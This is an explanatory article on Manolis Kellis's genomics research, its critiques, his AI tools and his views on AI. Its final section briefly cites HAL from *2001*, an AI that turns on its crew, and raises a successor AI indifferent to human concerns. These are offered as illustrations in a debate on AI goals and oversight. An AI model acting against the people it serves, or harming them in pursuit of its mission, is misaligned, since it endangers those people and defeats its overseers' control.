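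Kellis and colleagues concede that biochemical signals cannot prove function on their own. Their example is GATA1, a protein that is essential at some enhancers in developing red blood cells but also binds many places with no detectable effect. They accept that some of the RNA may be noise, and that a large part of the genome is active yet seems to evolve as if it had no function. They do not repeat the 80 percent figure, and they call the public maps "far more important than any interim estimate" of how much of the genome is functional.

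They argue that conservation misses a lot of functional DNA. Other ways of measuring constraint gave 12 to 15 percent of the genome instead of 5, and studies of human variation suggested that another 4 to 11 percent might be under constraint in our own lineage. Their best examples come from the genes for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. One enhancer there is active but barely conserved across mammals. Another stretch, which helps switch off the fetal version of these genes in adults, also shows almost no conservation across mammals, partly because this timing is specific to primates.

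These examples show that some DNA without deep conservation has a function. Graur's definition allows this, since selection can act in one lineage alone. The examples give little indication of how much such DNA there is. The later figure of 13 percent from 240 mammals supports Kellis's view that 5 percent was too low, but it is still far below 80 percent. The critics were largely right about the number, and the 2014 paper is closer to their position than its diplomatic tone suggests. The paper does not settle the argument over definitions. Kellis and colleagues write that no universal definition of function exists and recommend combining all three kinds of evidence, whereas the definition was Graur's main point.

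Combining the evidence has not produced agreement on a figure either. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combines 22 sets of conservation and biochemical data and predicts that 33.3 percent of the genome is functional, using a probability cutoff of 50 percent. ENCODE has become more careful. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in humans that "may serve functional roles".

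### Roadmap Epigenomics

ENCODE had relied heavily on cell lines, which laboratories grow for years and which can become different from normal tissue. The NIH started the Roadmap Epigenomics program in 2008 to map cells and tissues taken more directly from the body, such as brain, heart, fat, muscle and blood.

Mapping centers at several universities and institutes, with close to 175 researchers, made the Roadmap project's measurements, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reinterpreting the Human Genome* (2016). Kellis did not run those laboratories, but in 2009 his group received a grant to coordinate the integration and analysis of their data, and he led the weekly calls. The funding statement of the project's main paper, reproduced on the Lisan Wang Lab's *ROADMAP Epigenomics* page, also separates the two roles, listing five Roadmap program grants under other scientists' initials and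 Kellis's under NHGRI. He was the last of the paper's many authors, a position that usually goes to a senior leader, and many of those listed early came from his group.

The centers produced 2,805 data sets. In *Integrative analysis of 111 reference human epigenomes*, Kundaje, Meuleman and colleagues (2015) used 1,936 of these data sets to build 111 reference epigenomes, each with at least the five core histone marks. They added 16 epigenomes from ENCODE, learned the 15 chromatin states from the 60 samples with the best data, and then used those states to label all 127 epigenomes.

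On average, enhancers and promoters cover only about 5 percent of the genome in each sample, and 68 percent is in a "quiescent" state with almost none of the five marks. The 20 percent in the ENCODE table is higher partly because it combines many cell types, which use different enhancers. Promoters stay much the same from tissue to tissue, but enhancers vary so much that Kundaje and colleagues could group related tissues by their enhancer marks. Conserved elements outside genes were also about twice as common in DNA in the enhancer and promoter states as in the genome as a whole, so the two approaches partly agree.

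Most of the DNA variants that geneticists have linked to common diseases lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to guess. The team's most useful finding was that variants linked to a given trait tend to fall in the enhancers of tissues that matter for that trait. Laboratories can use this pattern to choose which cells to study first, though it does not identify the responsible variant. Kellis and his partners soon used the maps this way to study obesity and Alzheimer's disease.

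Marcelo Nóbrega, a gene-regulation expert at the University of Chicago who was working on the same obesity region, told MIT Technology Review that the map was "terrifically useful". Many samples were whole tissues, which limits the map's detail. A piece of brain contains several kinds of cell, so its map is an average and can hide an enhancer that only a rare cell type uses.

Larger collections have since absorbed the data. Kellis's group combined 10,000 maps across 800 samples and used them to annotate 30,000 places in the genome linked to 540 traits (Boix, James and colleagues, 2021, *Regulatory genomic circuitry of human disease loci by integrative epigenomics*). An international consortium has reprocessed Roadmap's data with data from other national projects into EpiATLAS, which covers more than 2,000 epigenomes, according to *Pan-cell type continuous chromatin state annotation of 1,698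 epigenomes*. Researchers who want a current map would probably start with one of these collections, but the idea of labeling the genome by chromatin state has lasted.

### Network deconvolution

In 2013 Kellis, Soheil Feizi, Daniel Marbach and Muriel Médard published a more general method, network deconvolution, designed to remove indirect links from networks. For example, if gene A affects gene B, and B affects C, then A and C will also tend to rise and fall together, although neither acts on the other directly. The researchers applied the method to gene regulation, contacts within proteins and a network of scientists who had written papers together.

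They write the direct links as a table of numbers, or matrix, *D*. Multiplying *D* by itself gives the effects that travel over two links, *D*³ gives those over three, and so on. If the observed matrix *O* is the sum of all these effects, then

*O* = *D* + *D*² + *D*³ + … = *D*(*I* − *D*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means the inverse. Solving for *D* gives the whole method in one line:

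*D* = *O*(*I* + *O*)⁻¹

Suppose that in a chain A–B–C, both direct links have a strength of 0.5 and A and C have no direct link. Adding up all the paths gives an observed strength of 1 for A–B and B–C, and 0.5 for A–C. Paths that return to their starting point put 0.5, 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal of *O*. From this matrix, the formula recovers the direct strengths exactly, giving 0.5 for A–B and B–C, and 0 for A–C.

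Real data do not come from this sum, however, as Nicolas Bray and Lior Pachter objected on Pachter's blog in February 2014. They argued that the paper had not justified applying the model to correlations and similar measures. They also objected that the program rescaled its input, needed settings that the paper had not properly explained, and had been run with different settings for different datasets. In a public reply, Feizi, Kellis and their coauthors defended the method, including the rescaling. The infinite sum has a finite value only if the direct links are weak enough, and rescaling guarantees that.

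A small calculation shows why the rescaling matters. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and C also 0.5, and A and C 0.25, as in a simple chain. With zeros on the diagonal, the formula correctly gives exactly 0 for A–C, but this amounts to inverting the correlation matrix, which statisticians had long done to find direct links. If all the correlations are halved first, the formula gives 0.25 for the two real links and about 0.07 for A–C. The false link is weaker relative to the real ones than it was in the original correlations, but it remains. Even when the model requires rescaling, it can change the answer, so users need to know the setting and how much the results depend on it.

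## How did his work turn to disease and AI, and what does he say about AI?

Geneticists find genetic associations by comparing the DNA of many thousands of people and looking for variants that are more common in those with a disease. This narrows the search to a region of the genome but seldom identifies the responsible variant, because people inherit neighboring variants together in blocks, and dozens can show the same association when only one has an effect.

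Most associated variants also lie outside protein-coding sequence, where there is no triplet code for working out what a change does. With the Roadmap maps, Kellis could at least look up which variants fell in likely enhancers, and in which tissues. In 2015, the year the project published its main results, he and his collaborators also published studies of obesity and Alzheimer's disease.

### One letter in FTO

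The strongest association with common obesity is in the first two introns of the gene *FTO* ("fat mass and obesity associated"). Frayling and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults with two copies of the risk version weigh about 3 kilograms more, on average, than adults with none. The associated region contains 89 common variants, none of which damages the FTO protein. Researchers still suspected *FTO* itself, largely because of experiments on mice.

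Melina Claussnitzer, Kellis and colleagues published a different answer in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. They first compared the block with the chromatin states of 127 samples. According to *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants*, the comparison revealed a likely enhancer 12,800 letters long, and data on gene activity then pointed to preadipocytes, the precursors of fat cells. A preadipocyte can become a white fat cell, which stores fat, or a beige one, which burns fat to make heat.

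Next they looked for the genes that the enhancer controls. Chromosomes fold, so an enhancer can touch a gene hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. The team settled on two distant genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which were about twice as active in developing fat cells with the risk version.

To choose among the 89 variants, the team looked for one that breaks a motif that evolution has preserved, much as Kellis had searched for motifs in yeast. They found it at rs1421085, where the usual letter is T and the risk version has C. The protein ARID5B can bind to the T version and reduce the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5*. The C keeps it from binding properly, so both genes become more active and more preadipocytes turn into white fat cells. The team measured about a fivefold drop in heat production.

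These links were plausible, but any of the other 88 variants might still have been responsible. To test this one, the team used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, to replace the C with a T in fat-cell precursors from a patient with the risk version. *IRX3* and *IRX5* became less active again, and heat production rose sevenfold. The edited and unedited cells came from the same person, and the researchers intended them to differ by only that letter.

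Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, wrote that the strategy greatly advanced the analysis of variants outside genes. That seems right, since few teams had traced an association to a single DNA letter and then reversed its effect. However, the sevenfold figure is for cells in a dish, and in people the whole block accounts for a few kilograms of body weight.

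### Fat or brain?

Marcelo Nóbrega's group at the University of Chicago had linked the region to *IRX3* a year earlier. They showed that the region, which lies inside *FTO*, contacts *IRX3*, and that in human brain samples the risk variants were associated with higher activity of *IRX3* but not of *FTO*. Mice without *IRX3* weighed 25 to 30 percent less than normal mice. Blocking *IRX3* only in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hunger and energy use, had similar effects.

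Claussnitzer and Kellis's team also blocked *Irx3* in mice, but in fat tissue. Their mice lost weight too, without eating less or moving more. The two results are compatible, because a gene can affect body weight through more than one organ, but they don't show how much of the effect in humans comes from each organ.

*FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* gives some of the evidence for and against an effect through the brain. Changing *Fto* activity in the hypothalamus of mice alters how much they eat, which suggests the brain is involved. But people with the risk version differ only subtly in what or how much they eat, and mice with less *Fto* have less fat even when they eat as much as other mice or more. A later paper, *Irx3 and Irx5*, argues that both genes regulate the formation of new neurons in the hypothalamus after birth.

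Studies also disagree about what *IRX3* does in fat. In the 2015 account, more *IRX3* means fewer heat-producing cells. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports the opposite and links rare variants of the gene to obesity. If that is correct, the risk version should make people leaner. But a 2023 follow-up, *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles*, again found that human beige fat cells with the risk version produce less heat. So the variant probably reduces heat production in fat, but the role of *IRX3* is less certain than the 2015 account implies.

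### Immune cells in Alzheimer's disease

Brains with Alzheimer's disease show inflammation, but researchers long could not tell whether it helped cause the disease or was a reaction to dying neurons. In 2015 Elizabeta Gjoneska, Kellis, the MIT neuroscientist Li-Huei Tsai and colleagues studied this in mice whose neurons begin to die when researchers switch on a harmful protein. They measured gene activity and seven histone marks at an early and a late stage, and compared the results with brain samples from people who had died with the disease.

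Immune genes and their enhancers became more active, while those involved in connections between neurons became less active. The team reported that the immune changes began before the neural ones.

Like many of the Roadmap maps, though, these measurements were averages over whole tissue. *Late onset Alzheimer's disease genetics implicates microglial pathways in disease risk* points out that the pattern may partly reflect a change in the mix of cells, because a diseased brain has fewer neurons and more microglia, the brain's immune cells. Immune genes would then seem more active even if no single cell had changed.

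The enhancers that had become more active in the mice were mostly immune enhancers, and DNA variants associated with Alzheimer's were unusually common in their human counterparts. People inherit these variants, so the disease can't have caused them. This genetic evidence supports a causal role for immune cells, even if the mouse measurements exaggerate how much each cell changes.

### Forty-eight donors

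Measuring cells separately avoids the problem of averages. In 2019 Hansruedi Mathys, Kellis, Tsai and colleagues published the first study of Alzheimer's to measure gene activity in individual cell nuclei. They took about 80,000 nuclei from the prefrontal cortex of 48 donors, half of whom had some degree of Alzheimer's pathology. The strongest changes appeared early and differed between cell types. Later changes were more alike across cell types and mainly involved responses to stress.

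The study was very influential, and four years later Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023) seriously challenged it in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*. They objected mainly to a test that treated every cell as an independent observation, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. Cells from one donor share that person's genes, age, medicines and manner of death, so a thousand cells from one person provide much less information about Alzheimer's than one cell from each of a thousand people.

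Suppose a study measures a gene in 1,000 cells from each of 48 donors, and 10 percent of the variation comes from differences between donors. The effective number of independent cells is

48,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 476

A test that counts all 48,000 cells makes the margin of error about ten times too small, so a difference that chance would produce a third of the time looks practically impossible to get by chance. Measuring more cells barely helps, because even with a million from each donor, the effective number would stay just under 480.

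Murphy and colleagues instead added up the counts for each cell type within each donor, so that each donor counted once. On the same processed data, they found 26 changed genes, 549 times fewer than the 14,274 from the cell-by-cell test. That headline figure somewhat overstates the gap, because Mathys and colleagues also ran a test that took donors into account and published only the 1,031 genes that passed both tests. Their published list was about 40 times as long as Murphy's.

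In the most damaging check, Murphy and colleagues shuffled the donors between the patient and control groups 100 times, which should have left almost no changed genes to find. The cell-by-cell test still found many, and found more in cell types with more cells. They didn't run the shuffled data through both original tests together, so the check doesn't show how many of the 1,031 genes are false. But the number of genes on that list also rose almost in step with the number of cells, which is a reason to doubt them.

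They also objected to the quality of the cells. A high share of RNA from mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy, often means the cell was dying. More than 16,000 of the nuclei in the original analysis exceeded a common limit of 10 percent, and some neurons were above 75 percent.

The 26 genes are not a definitive list either. When Murphy and colleagues applied their test to data they had cleaned themselves, they found 16 genes, only two of which (*NAMPT* and *PTPRG*) were also among the 26 for the same cell type. Several others among the 26, such as *PF4* and *PPBP*, are best known from platelets, so traces of blood in the samples may explain them. The typical gene among the 26 differed about fivefold in activity between patients and controls, compared with about 12 percent in the cell-by-cell results. With 48 donors, a strict test will miss most small but real changes.

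Still, 25 of the 26 were in microglia, where much of the inherited risk seems to act. This fits the 2015 genetic result better than the original analysis, in which only 3 percent of the changed genes were in microglia.

Later researchers have acted on the criticism. For example, *Single-cell machine learning uncovers genetically anchored, cell-type specific programs of Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) includes a check on about 50,000 nuclei chosen with Murphy's stricter filters.

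The best remedy is more donors, and in 2023 Kellis and Tsai's groups published an atlas of 2.3 million nuclei from 427 people. Kellis's group has since applied a method called Cell-Projected Phenotypes to 3.4 million cells from nearly 600 donors, according to MIT CSAIL. An ordinary comparison gives every cell from a patient the same label, although some may be healthy. The new method projects clinical information about the donor onto individual cells, so cells from one person can score differently. The group reports that this greatly increases the number of disease-associated genes it detects. Given the dispute over the 2019 data, whether the same genes turn up in new donors is a more useful test of the method than how many it detects.

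### Mantis, AffinityNet and SPHINX

Kellis worked on image recognition and robotics as a student, so his recent AI projects are partly a return to an old interest. They also follow from his disease research, which produces more data and possible drug targets than a laboratory can examine by hand.

Mantis is a platform for exploring large collections of documents, molecules, patient records and other data. A model turns each item into a long list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists, and Mantis draws the items as points on a map. Users can select a region, look for clusters, add notes, or have AI agents work on part of the map. Kellis's group calls this "cognitive cartography" and has also applied it to real estate and company records.

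More unusually, the group claims that the map is mainly for the AI. An agent that works from a marked region of a map can point to the data behind its answer, which is harder for a chatbot that answers from memory. But a flat map has to distort distances, because at most three points on it can all be equally far from one another, whereas 301 points can be if each is described by a list of 300 numbers. Two items can therefore look close on the map without being very similar, so it matters whether the agents use the flat map or the full lists.

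MIT CSAIL says Mantis beats leading language models by over 30 percent at retrieving, combining and organizing information. CSAIL doesn't name the models or the tests, or explain whether 30 percent is a relative gain or a difference in score. Until someone publishes those details, the figure is closer to a promotional claim than a research result.

AffinityNet applies a similar idea to drugs. The group trained it on data about which molecules bind to which proteins, so that it represents both as lists of numbers in one shared space. It can then predict how strongly a molecule will bind by comparing two lists, instead of simulating how the molecule fits into the protein. This explains how it could screen a million compounds in 30 seconds, as MIT CSAIL reports, but a fast screen can still be inaccurate. If 100 of those million compounds bind and the program wrongly accepts 1 percent of the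 rest, a chemist gets about 10,000 false leads and at most 100 true ones.

The same page also includes a claim of "nanomolar resolution", again without describing a test. Drugs that bind at nanomolar concentrations bind tightly. For laboratory checks, the group uses brain organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from patients' cells. It hopes to build treatments from parts that each target a process such as inflammation or cholesterol transport, and to reuse those parts across diseases. This approach would make sense if Alzheimer's is several overlapping problems that differ from patient to patient, as Kellis believes.

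SPHINX is a team of AI agents meant to do more of the research itself. The agents read the literature, propose hypotheses, analyze data and run simulated experiments, then recommend real experiments for people to carry out. Those real experiments matter because an agent that repeated the cell-by-cell test on the 2019 Alzheimer's data, for example, could have based its hypotheses on thousands of wrongly identified genes.

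### Kellis on AI

Kellis is a frequent guest on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher. He had appeared three times by October 2020, when they discussed the biology of disease. He gave his fullest public statement on AI in a later episode, *Evolution of Human Civilization and Superintelligent AI*, which Fridman released on April 21, 2023. Summify's machine-generated summary of the episode covers his main arguments, but mostly not in his own words.

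Kellis described the history of life as a history of information processing. Bacteria sense chemicals and move toward food, animals later evolved eyes, and humans evolved brains that can build AI. He thought self-replicating AI might be the next stage. Evolution adds new layers to old ones, so humans still have the emotions and instincts of their ancestors. Kellis called these "baggage" but valued them as a source of creativity, and thought AI lacked them.

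This is a reasonable but selective account of history, since most living things are still microbes and show no sign of moving toward intelligence. It is a weaker argument for welcoming the next stage, because evolution has no aims and a successor that processes more information may not care about anything people care about.

When discussing AI's risks, Kellis cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, as an example of an AI whose mission conflicts with what people want. He therefore wanted developers to set an AI's goals carefully and keep the ability to revise them. But he also suggested treating an advanced AI as a partner, or as a child who will one day surpass its parents, and thought mutual trust might produce better alignment than servitude.

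His own account of baggage weakens the comparison. Parents can usually trust their grown children partly because the children inherit the same emotions and social instincts. If AI has none of these, treating it well may not make it kind in return.

The conversation took place a month after the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kellis opposed a pause because it could delay safer and more capable systems along with dangerous ones. He preferred continued research, open-source models that more people could test, and strict rules against specific harmful uses.

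In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the main reason on the other side, which is that laws and societies take time to adapt. He also stressed that the letter concerned only the largest systems, so most AI research could have continued. Kellis's preference for rules against misuse has another gap, because HAL did harm without a malicious user. A developer who publishes a model also can't take it back if someone later finds it dangerous.

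Bengio's point about time has become more pressing. By September 2026, AI had begun to speed up its own development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The case against a pause had also changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the US couldn't stop because China wouldn't, an argument that doesn't depend on Kellis's view that further research makes AI safer.

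Kellis was optimistic about how AI would change work. He expected it to take over routine tasks and much intellectual production, so that people could move from jobs to vocations, such as art, and get more from a few creative hours a day. But most people work because they need the pay, so cheaper intellectual goods will free them only if they receive some of the gains. Whether they do depends more on taxes, ownership and bargaining power than on what AI can do.

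In education, he hoped AI tutors would give more people good individual teaching and help them find their particular talents, while schools moved from memorization toward critical thinking. But students who can always get the answer from a tutor may skip the effort that teaches them to think critically, so the results would depend a lot on how schools used the tutors.

His group's recent work puts more emphasis on being able to inspect AI. The undated MIT CSAIL profile, written after April 2025 judging by its citation count, contrasts "glass-box" collaboration, in which a user can trace each conclusion to particular data, with "opaque language generation". In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Potential of AI with CSAIL Professor Manolis Kellis*, also undated, he discusses AI mainly as a way to understand each patient's genetics and develop targeted treatments.
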